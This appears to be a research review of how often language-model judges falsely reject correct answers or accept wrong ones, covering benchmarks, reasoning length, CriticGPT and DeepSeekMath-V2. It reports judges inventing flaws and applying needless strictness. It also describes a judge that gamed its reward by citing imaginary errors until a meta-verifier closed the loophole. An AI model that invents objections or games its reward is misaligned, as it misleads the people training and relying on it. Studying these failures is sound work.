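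If judges reject correct responses because their own solutions are wrong, judges that are better at solving problems should do so less often. Zhou and colleagues tested this with balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate for correct responses and the rejection rate for incorrect ones. On problems of medium difficulty, it rose steadily with the judge's own success rate (the correlation was above 0.9). On hard problems, being a better solver hardly helped. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and was below 50%, worse than chance, on hard language problems. One possible reason is that hard multiple-choice questions often have a tempting wrong option. A judge that chooses it accepts responses that made the same mistake and rejects the rest, including correct ones.

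### Right answers with bad reasoning

Zhou and colleagues checked only the final answers, so some of the rejections counted as false may be justified. A right answer is more likely to be lucky when the problem is hard, and a model can guess on a multiple-choice test.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested good models on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was also flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen for having produced flawed reasoning before, the rates on ordinary problems should be much lower. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, estimated the rate at 7% for a widely used set of training solutions whose makers had checked only the final answers. On data like that, a judge that assessed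 the reasoning perfectly would appear to have a false rejection rate of 7%.

Wu and colleagues also built OPV-Bench, a test set that avoids the problem. It contains about 2,200 solutions by language models, shortened to their essential steps. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or noted that there was none, so a solution counts as correct only if all of its steps are correct. An earlier benchmark of this type, ProcessBench, has become too easy. Three open or openly documented reasoning-era models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-Max-Preview and gpt-oss-120b, correctly judged whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error 95% to 96% of the time. Wu and colleagues think this is because the solutions came from older models without a reasoning phase, which make more elementary mistakes. On OPV-Bench, the same three judges were right only 72% to 76% of the time.

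The main results for OPV-Bench give each judge's accuracy and F1 score, not its false rejection rate, but one can work out a minimum for that rate. The F1 score here combines two shares: how many of the accepted solutions are correct, and how many of the correct solutions the judge accepts. If a is the share of all solutions that are correct and that the judge accepts, then:

a = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ [2 × (1 − F1)]

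For the most lenient judge, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a is 47%, so at least 47% of the solutions are correct. For gpt-oss-120b, a is only 37%, so it rejected at least 10 of every 47 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of at least 20%. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the minimum is 16%. On ProcessBench, the same calculation gives at least 6% for gpt-oss-120b, and more than half of its few errors there were false rejections.

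Each of these verdicts is a majority vote over eight runs, so a mistake in one or two runs can't explain why the judges rejected correct solutions.

Wu and colleagues also ran the test with the answer key in the judge's prompt. If the judges' own wrong solutions caused most of the false rejections, the key should have prevented them. It made little difference. The share of solutions that gpt-oss-120b rightly accepted rose from 37% to 39%, and none of the other general-purpose models gained more than about 2 points. A key can't help with problems that ask for a proof, which may partly explain the small gains. But these judges seem to have objected mostly to the reasoning rather than the answer.

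### Proofs

A judge can fault a proof only for its reasoning. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs that language models had written for university problems, some from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts decided whether each proof was valid and distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. Eleven models then judged every proof four times. The table gives their average error rates in per cent.

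| Judge | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 62.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 61.3 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5 | 44.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 21.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 21.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 29.4 |
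| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 35.0 |

(The identical rates for gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2 may be a copying error in the paper.)

All eleven judges were more likely to accept an invalid proof than to reject a valid one. Kong and colleagues regard these false acceptances as the main weakness. But the table also shows that the judges differ in strictness at least as much as in skill, since false acceptances mostly fall as false rejections rise down the table. Only GPT-5.2 is plainly worse than another judge, because GPT-5.5 makes both errors less often.

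Kong and colleagues sorted the false rejections of two judges by cause. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs, 12 because it was too strict and 5 because it interpreted something differently from the experts.

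Some of these objections exaggerate a real omission, such as when a judge complains that a proof skips a step which textbooks routinely skip. Others are invented, such as when a judge treats an equivalent formulation as an error. The category covers both, so the figures can't show how many of the 94 flaws GPT-5.5 invented. They do suggest that the reason for false rejections has changed. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested often failed to solve the problem, whereas GPT-5.5 applies a stricter standard than the experts did.

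In a smaller comparison with similar results, Kong and colleagues measured how well each model wrote and judged proofs, using 91 proofs for 31 of the doctoral-level problems. The better provers were much better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49, which could be chance with only eleven models). GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the best prover, rejected 47% of the valid proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked in the middle, rejected fewer than 1%.

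A judge's strictness also depends on its training data. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 to judge proofs better and measured its errors on 94 held-out proofs. Before this training, the model rejected 24% of the valid ones. After training with additional expert labels, most of them for flawed proofs, it rejected 43%. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples. The false rejection rate fell to 19%.

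In the finished system, the judge examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are positive. This raised the share of valid proofs rejected by only two points, from 19% for a single run to 21%. If the runs were independent, it would have risen to about 81% (1 − 0.81⁸). So the runs must reject almost exactly the same valid proofs, and asking the same judge again would rarely reverse a false rejection.

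Judges can also penalise a correct response when the problem itself is wrong. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes a task to prove an "if and only if" statement about minimum spanning trees, the lowest-weight sets of links that connect every point in a network. One direction of the statement is false. Some strong models gave a counterexample, and the judges marked them down for not following the instructions. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview described the insight as better than the problem statement but still deducted a tenth of the marks. Models "proved" another false statement by wrongly claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a kind of number system. Nearly all the judges gave those proofs 0.9 out of 1, the same score Gemini gave the valid counterexample.

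### Short factual answers

Questions with short factual answers are easier to mark, particularly if the judge has the key. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges the reference answers to 400 trivia questions and had them mark the responses of nine models with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Human markers agreed almost perfectly on this task. The judges are old by now, but some of them occasionally rejected a response that copied a reference answer word for word, an error that neither a wrong solution nor a strict standard can explain.

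The best of these judges made more false rejections than false acceptances, although Thakur and colleagues also conclude that judges tend to be lenient when in doubt. Both can be true because most answers were probably correct. In their fitted statistical model, GPT-4 Turbo gives the right verdict 87% of the time and marks the answer correct in 69% of the remaining cases. This implies a false rejection rate of about 4% (0.13 × 0.31) and a false acceptance rate of about 9% (0.13 × 0.69). If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge would wrongly reject about 32 and wrongly accept about 18.

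Two judges can have opposite faults on the same type of question. For *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) needed a judge for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They checked by hand 100 verdicts from each of three candidate judges, all of which had the answer key.

| Judge | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
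| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 4% |

Every error involved units. The prompt specified that "10" and "$10" are equivalent, but GPT-4o was still too strict about units and Gemma was too lenient. Neither judge had to solve the problem because both had the answer key, so the only disagreement was over how closely an answer had to match it.

Without a key, a judge has to rely on memory, and it may not recognise something that exists. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) examines a factual question in programming, whether the functions a program calls exist in the library it uses. A language model judged patches written by Codestral, a coding model. It flagged 10 valid calls as made up, which was half of all its flags, and missed 8 calls that were made up. A tool that looks the names up raised no false alarms. The judge must have flagged much less than half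 of all the valid calls, because most calls in a program are normally valid.

### Showing the judge how the answer came about

A factual answer of one or two words gives a judge little evidence to assess. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether it helps to show the judge the reasoning that led to the answer. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Ten judges assessed the answers, first without the reasoning and then with it. The judges wrote no analysis of their own.

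Tu and colleagues define conservativeness as the proportion of correct answers that the judge rejects, which is the false rejection rate, but their tables give correct answers that were rejected as a proportion of all answers. For example, Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-32B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Of these answers, 35.6% were correct. The judge accepted 63.8% of all the answers, and the wrong answers it accepted were 36.8% of the total. The correct answers it accepted were therefore 27.0% of the total, and the correct answers it rejected were 8.6%, which is the table's figure for conservativeness.

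When the judge saw the reasoning, conservativeness fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, or from 24% to 1% as a share of the correct answers. But the judge now accepted almost everything, including 91% of the wrong answers, so this was not the great improvement it appears to be. The table converts five judges' results on the same answers into the usual error rates, in per cent.

| Judge | False rejections, answer only | False rejections, with reasoning | False acceptances, answer only | False acceptances, with reasoning |
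|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 1 | 57 | 91 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 38 | 5 | 23 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 10 | 32 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15 | 22 | 48 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 79 | 2 | 2 |

The reasoning made the weaker judges more likely to accept answers, but it made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to. Claude's rates look terrible, probably in large part because the instructions told the judge to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A judge that says "uncertain" hasn't claimed that the answer is wrong, let alone invented a flaw in it. The effect in training could still be the same if the developer rewards only answers judged "certain".

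The effect of seeing the reasoning also depends on how persuasive it is. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Natural Questions, seeing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87%. Claude's false rejection rate rose from 8% to 22%, and its false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%.

On GSM8K the reasoning was more useful, at least for correct answers. GPT-4o's false rejection rate for DeepSeek-V3.1's answers fell from 34% to 2%, and Claude's from 43% to 12%. A judge that has to reply in one word can follow written arithmetic more easily than it can do its own. The harm from wrongly accepted answers is hard to measure because only 22 of the 500 answers were wrong. GPT-4o accepted 5 of them without the reasoning and 16 with it.

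In another experiment, Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. GPT-4o had accepted 48.6% of the answers before the change but accepted only 18.4% after it. Even if every answer it accepted was correct, it rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted just 1%, so it rejected at least 98% of the correct ones. When the statements came at the end of the reasoning instead, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2%. The irrelevant statements are a fault in the reasoning, but the judges' task was to assess the answer.

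Some of this study's figures are unreliable. In the main results for HotpotQA, the other factual dataset, Claude's acceptance rates are identical to Llama 3 8B's and don't fit the rest of Claude's row, so someone must have copied them by mistake. The rows used in the comparisons above do add up.

### Why the rates can't be combined

No single false rejection rate covers judges of maths and facts, and the evidence doesn't settle whether they are too harsh or too lenient, though much of it points to leniency. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. But that share depends on how many of the answers were correct, as the trivia example shows.

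Judges are often lenient with human work as well. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by two points or more in 64 cases. In 46 of these, it was typically too generous, giving credit for work that followed from a mistake or overlooking a gap in the logic. In the other 18, it had trouble with skipped steps or an unusual layout. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks always differed by less than two points. The same judges did better on solutions by language models. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right mark to 68% of those, compared with 38% of the students' answers. Test results on human work may therefore make a judge look worse than it would be in training, where it marks only the policy's responses.

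These results can't be converted into a false rejection rate, because a mark that is two points off is not a rejection. Even where two tests do measure the same rate, the results for a single judge can be far apart:

| Judge | Test material | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | ProcessBench | at least 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OPV-Bench | at least 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 888 proofs (Kong and colleagues) | 4.8% |
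| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | All 888 proofs (Kong and colleagues) | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 94 proofs held back from training | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 91 doctoral-level proofs | 47% |

One reason is that "correct" means something different in each test. For Zhou and colleagues it means that the final answer matches the key, for Wu and colleagues that no step is wrong, and for Kong and colleagues that no error is fatal. If a judge rejects a valid proof because of a small slip, that is a mistake by Kong and colleagues' standard but not by Wu and colleagues'. On its own, this difference should make false rejections more common on the 888 proofs than on OPV-Bench. But for gpt-oss-120b they are much rarer on the proofs, so other differences between the tests, such as the prompts or the mix of problems, must outweigh it.

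The choice of test cases also affects the rates. Wu and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both had a model judge each candidate solution several times and kept mainly those on which its verdicts disagreed. This makes good use of the experts' time but fills the test with borderline cases. A policy in training also produces many solutions that are easy to judge, and the same judges would probably make fewer false rejections on those.

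## Experiments that vary how much the judge reasons

A judge's false rejection rate differs so much between tests that comparing a reasoning judge in one study with a non-reasoning judge in another reveals little about reasoning. That takes an experiment that keeps the test cases fixed and varies the reasoning. Researchers have run several, but "more reasoning" means four different things in them. (A token, the usual measure of length, is a word or part of a word.)

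| What changes | Effect on false rejections |
|---|---|
| The judge explains its verdict afterwards | No consistent effect, though requesting a fix as well raised them |
| The judge writes more tokens before its verdict | Little change in strong judges, increases in some weaker ones under particular instructions |
| The developer uses a model trained to reason | No good evidence of an increase |
| The developer collects several judgements | Depends on the rule for combining them |

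The evidence on explanations after the verdict comes from Jin and Chen's code judges. These judges gave their verdict before explaining it, so only the wording of the request could have affected the verdict. The other three changes can all affect how the judge reaches its decision.

### Why more reasoning could help or hurt

A judge that reasons for longer can make more checks, and each check is another chance to report a flaw that isn't there. Suppose a judge makes n independent checks on a correct response, each with probability q of producing a false objection, and never withdraws an objection. Then:

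False rejection rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, five checks give a false rejection rate of 10% and twenty checks give 33%. But a judge that reasons longer can also reconsider an objection and drop it, which the formula leaves out. Only an experiment can determine whether longer reasoning adds more false objections than it removes.

Elasky and colleagues found that their judges' two kinds of error had different causes. On puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids, 89% to 100% of the false acceptances happened because the judge reran the worked examples and never tested the rule on the remaining grid. When the judges rejected a correct answer, they had usually done plenty of work, but they had typically derived a slightly different rule and argued from that. If other judges behave this way, extra reasoning should reduce false acceptances more reliably than false rejections.

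### What an accuracy figure can hide

Most of these experiments report only accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy can improve while false rejections get much worse. Here is an invented example with 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses:

| | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| Long reasoning | 14 | 4 | 82% |

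With long reasoning instead of short, the judge's accuracy rises by two points, but its false rejection rate rises from 10% to 28%. If this judge supplied rewards for a policy that gets 900 of 1,000 responses right, it would wrongly reject 252 of the correct responses with long reasoning and 90 with short reasoning.

Judges with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they reject successful work. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's actions and thoughts. People had labelled 440 of the test runs as successful and 579 as failed. GPT-5.2 was 83.9% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 83.3% accurate, but GPT-5.2 rejected 27% of the successful runs and accepted 8% of the failed ones, while Gemini rejected 4.5% and accepted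 26%.

Training can also make a judge stricter. After Sun and colleagues trained their own judge with reinforcement learning, it caught more failed runs but also rejected more successful ones, and its overall ability to tell the two apart hardly changed.

### Reasoning effort in strong judges

Sun and colleagues also ran four judges at two reasoning settings each. More reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The team concludes that extra thinking helps weak judges most. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Qwen models went from no thinking to thinking, while the Claude models went from a very high setting to an even higher one.

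GPT-5.5's accuracy was 89.0% at medium reasoning effort, 89.5% at high effort and 90.4% at extra-high effort. From medium to extra-high, it gained 14 correct verdicts out of 1,019. These results don't separate wrongly accepted runs from wrongly rejected ones. The judge could have made 14 fewer mistakes of either kind, or it could have caught 24 more failed runs and rejected 10 more successful ones, which would raise the false rejection rate by 2.3 points.

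Kong and colleagues' test on university-level proofs reports each type of error separately for GPT-5.5. Each error rate changed by only half a percentage point between high and extra-high effort. GPT-5.5 is a strict judge of proofs, but it was just as strict at the lower of these two settings. The comparison covers only the top of the effort range, and the first few thousand tokens of reasoning might matter more than the last.

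*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests a judge with no reasoning effort and with medium effort on 38 pairs of clinical notes, where it had to notice missing information. The judge detected 31.2% of the omissions without reasoning and 25.0% with it, and its false-alarm rate was 9.4% in both conditions. This is weak evidence that reasoning leaves false alarms unchanged. The percentages fit 10, 8 and 3 cases out of 32, so the difference in detection may be two notes. The detection rate also comes from trying different cut-offs, and the false-alarm rates may be identical only because of the cut-offs chosen.

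Shen and colleagues tested code reviewers at three effort levels. The reviewers averaged only three false rejections per combination of model and effort level, so only a large effect of effort would be noticeable.

### From 10 tokens to 8,192

*SLMJury* has the widest gap between its short and long reasoning limits. It tests 13 small open models as judges with a limit of either 10 tokens, enough only for a one-word verdict, or 8,192 tokens, enough for many pages of analysis before the verdict. The judges marked answers to eight sets of questions and could see the reference answers. Eight of the 13 models were more accurate with the short limit on mathematics, and eight were more accurate with the long limit on general reasoning.

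Qwen2.5-3B lost the most on mathematics. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified school word problems, its accuracy fell from 96.01% to 85.50%. Most of its errors came from accepting wrong answers rather than inventing errors in correct ones. They were concentrated on responses with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the reasoning and found the steps plausible. A judge with the answer key could have avoided these errors by checking the final answer against it.

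The difference between the two prompts may explain part of the loss. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is all it needs when it has the key. The long prompt told it to reason step by step, which could mislead it. The individual judges' results fit this explanation fairly well. Of the eight judges that scored above 90% on GSM-Plus with a one-word verdict, seven did worse with the long limit. All five that scored below 90% did better, perhaps because they couldn't reliably match answers in one word.

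Other judges gained a lot from the long limit. On WinoGrande, which tests the ability to work out what an ambiguous word such as a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B rose 23 points, from 71.43% to 94.55%. *SLMJury* attributes such changes to the type of task, since deciding what a pronoun refers to takes several steps. But Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.55% to 75.49% on the same test, and Qwen3-14B was already at 93% with one word, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation. For the Qwen3 models, the long limit also switched on a thinking mode that uses random sampling, so the number of tokens wasn't the only thing that changed.

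One experiment in *SLMJury* did produce over-criticism. Adding an instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy with the long limit from 87.61% to 75.70%, because the judge second-guessed correct answers. With the short limit, its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller effect, losing 5.4 points with the long limit and 0.1 with the short one. Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B changed by less than 0.2 points with the long limit. Long reasoning can therefore amplify an instruction to find fault, at least in some small models.

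How a judge uses extra tokens seems to matter more than how many it has. In Jin and Chen's 2025 experiments, judges usually accepted more of the correct programs when they analysed the code before giving a verdict. But when Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before its verdict, it rejected more correct programs.

### Why long analyses go with false rejections

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to showing that the length of the reasoning itself causes a judge's mistakes. Rao and colleagues trained a small model (1 billion parameters) to decide whether a document supports a claim. The model writes its reasoning before answering yes or no. The researchers sorted its judgements on about 29,300 test claims by the length of the reasoning and divided them into ten equal groups.

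Balanced accuracy was highest in the groups with medium-length reasoning. When its reasoning was very short, the model accepted claims too readily, often because they repeated words from the document. It rejected more of the supported claims when its reasoning was very long.

Rao and colleagues describe the change using precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the model accepts, or 1 minus the false rejection rate. Because both have the same numerator, recall is lower than precision exactly when false rejections outnumber false acceptances. Recall was lower than precision for the longest analyses and higher for short ones. But this comparison depends on the number of each type of error, so a larger proportion of supported claims among the long cases could explain part of the pattern.

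Even if the false rejection rate itself rises with length, length may not be the cause. The model set the length of its own analyses, and it wrote more when a claim was hard or required evidence from several places. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of easy correct responses and 30% of hard ones, however long it reasons, and writes a long analysis for 10 out of 100 easy responses and 80 out of 100 hard ones. On average, it would wrongly reject 24.5 of the 90 responses with long analyses, or 27%, and 10.5 of the 110 with short ones, or 10%. The false rejection rate would be nearly three times as high for long analyses, but shortening them wouldn't lower it because the judge's errors depend only on difficulty in this example.

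The same correlation appears when models solve problems instead of judging. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on a legal reasoning task when its answer was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. This difference alone doesn't show that the extra tokens made the answers wrong.

Very long analyses can also result from a malfunction. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when an open reasoning model judged mathematical solutions, its accurate judgements were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while the inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000. Many of the long judgements got stuck in a loop or never reached a verdict. These count as errors, even though the judge may not have rejected the solution.

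Researchers have to set the length themselves to find out whether it is the cause. Khalifa and colleagues did this on 200 problems by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" whenever the judge had finished. The untrained judge's score fell after 16,000 tokens, but a version they had trained on 1,000 examples of good checking made better use of the extra tokens. The score combines two errors, accepting wrong responses and rejecting correct ones, so it doesn't show whether the untrained judge became too harsh.

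Forced rechecking could plausibly cause false rejections in judges that solve the problem themselves. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered a competition problem with 220, was made to continue, decided that it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198. A judge that did the same would reject a correct response of 220 as an overcount. Across 60 competition problems, however, that model's accuracy rose from 28% with 500 tokens to 56% with 12,000, and fell by only one percentage point at 16,000. So for most of that range, more tokens should give a judge a better solution to compare responses with.

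### Models trained to reason

Unlike an ordinary model, a reasoning model has been rewarded in training for working through problems and checking its own steps. Turning on a thinking mode makes use of this training and also lets the model write more, so experiments that turn it on or off change both at once.

Zhou and colleagues used models without extended reasoning in their main study of verification, then repeated parts of it with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. As in the main study, both judges accepted fewer correct responses as the problems got harder, in mathematics, knowledge questions and language reasoning. The thinking judges also caught more wrong responses on easier problems, whereas difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the judges in the main study caught them. Errors by stronger writers remained harder to catch.

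This pattern makes sense if a thinking judge solves the easier problems correctly and notices when a wrong response disagrees with its solution. On hard problems, its own solution is still often wrong, so it can reject correct responses that disagree with it. The trends show that thinking didn't eliminate false rejections, but not whether it raised or lowered their rate at a given difficulty.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studied judges that vet an agent's actions in advance. It tested Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using the same weights, and the model's false rejection rate on long inputs exceeded 93% in both modes.

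*SLMJury* compares ordinary models with relatives trained to reason, both with the long limit. Phi-4-Reasoning was slightly more accurate than Phi-4 (88.24% against 87.17%), but Phi-4-mini-Reasoning was less accurate than Phi-4-mini (83.32% against 87.61%) and scored 12 points lower on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 1.7% of Phi-4-mini-Reasoning's responses contained no readable verdict and counted as errors. The results show that training a model to reason doesn't always make it a better judge, but because they are again accuracy figures, they can't show that it makes a judge harsher.

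Training a model specifically to reason about verification looks more useful. Rao and colleagues' model achieved a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 57.5% for a version trained on the same cases to answer without reasoning. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to false rejections and false acceptances, so the model can't have gained 20.6 points just by becoming stricter. The two error rates together must have fallen by about 41 points, so the false rejection rate could have risen only if the false acceptance rate fell by more than that.

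The size of the gain is somewhat suspect because something else may have gone wrong with the version without reasoning. On a set of scientific claims, that version scored only 21.7%, far below the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Telling the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its balanced accuracy on the main test from 55.7% to 51.4%, so the training on worked examples probably mattered more than the additional text.

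### Several judgements on one response

A developer can also spend more computation by asking several times. The effect on false rejections then depends on how the developer combines the answers. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 10% of correct responses, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for rejecting the response | False rejection rate |
|---|---|
| At least one judge rejects it | 27.1% |
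| At least two judges reject it | 2.8% |
| All three judges reject it | 0.1% |

The rule in the first row lets any one judge reject a response, which also catches more bad responses. The individual judges have not become more critical.

Real judges share many of their mistakes, so combining their verdicts changes the results less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Sun and colleagues gained about a point from a majority vote of their top three judges. When Kong and colleagues ran one judge eight times and let any single run reject a response, the false rejection rate hardly rose.

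Repeated judgements are more useful against random errors. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge on the same agent runs with some randomness in the judge's output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed, although accuracy stayed about the same. These changes would add noise to the reward of a policy trained on single verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues compared several separate checks with one long check that kept revising itself, giving both methods the same number of tokens. They performed about equally well, though the separate checks were sometimes slightly better.

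Judges can become less accurate when they read one another's arguments. *SLMJury* had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate their verdicts for up to five rounds. Their final accuracy was 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for a single copy. When the copies disagreed at the start, one with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases after reading the others' arguments. Such a change could mean rejecting a correct response or accepting a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues ran debates in which one model defended an answer and a second, the critic, assessed it before a judge decided. For every pair of models, the critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it made up objections to correct ones.

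## Human and model checks of whether claimed flaws exist

Verdict counts show how often judges reject correct work, but to find out whether the claimed flaws exist, a checker has to compare each objection with the response itself, because an objection can sound coherent and still be wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read the explanations that judges gave for wrong verdicts. They could infer the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right verdict from only 2%.

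### CriticGPT and the "fake problem" question

OpenAI made an early large attempt at this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code, to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT quotes passages from a program and comments on each, but gives no verdict.

To evaluate it, contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique caught a particular bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained at least one "nitpick", and whether it contained at least one "fake problem" (an invented flaw). They also rated its conciseness and overall quality.

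The known bug was often one that a contractor had planted in a ChatGPT answer and described in writing. Raters agreed much more on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it contained a fake problem. One person's judgment that a problem is invented is therefore noisy evidence, even from contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python.

In one printed example, CriticGPT made two main complaints about a short encryption program. The caption states that at least one of its comments is invented but doesn't specify which. CriticGPT was correct that the program throws away the tag that would reveal tampering. Its other complaint was that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name and risks a clash with an older library. The clash can happen, but the name is the library's normal one, so this comment, or at least half of it, is probably invented.

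McAleese and colleagues also built a search procedure that controls how much the critic complains. It forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that a reward model scores highest. (The reward model predicts the contractors' overall ratings.) After four rounds it has 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

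Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, another has five comments and a score of 0.4, and each comment adds λ to the score. The short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9 when λ is 0.1, but the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6 when λ is 0.3. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues could not determine the best λ for training ChatGPT, because that would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

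Having contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques improved this trade-off. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. These human-CriticGPT teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors did. Their critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided contractors'. Overall, raters didn't like the teams' critiques any better than CriticGPT's. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided contractors' in 63% of comparisons, and preferred the teams' critiques to unaided contractors' in 60%.

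All the programs in these tests had known bugs, so the results concern false claims about faulty code and don't give a false rejection rate. The closest test to one on correct work used ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The other 76% must include both minor and invented problems, in unknown proportions.

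Human checking also has limits on hard material. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly change their accuracy.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: scoring the analysis as well as the score

Shao and colleagues trained a model to do this kind of checking for proofs. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the judge's reward depended only on whether it followed the output format and how close its score came to the expert's (1 − |s′ − s|).

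This let the judge justify the right score for a flawed proof by citing imaginary errors. But if it invented an error in a correct proof and lowered the score, it lost reward because the score moved away from the expert's 1.

To close the loophole, experts graded the judge's analyses. Their instructions were roughly as follows:

- If every defect that the analysis claims is unfounded, it gets 0.
- If some are unfounded and some are real, it gets 0.5.
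- If all are real, or if it claims none, it gets 1, unless it is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit the defects it found, in which case it gets 0.5.

Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. It checks whether the proof really contains what the analysis attributes to it and whether each claimed defect is a defect. The rules tell it to ignore any errors that the judge missed. The judge's new reward is a product:

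Reward = format × score reward × analysis quality

The table works this out for some typical cases, assuming that the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Proof | Judge's response | Score reward | Analysis quality | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed (expert score 0) | Gives 0 for a real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | Gives 0 for an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
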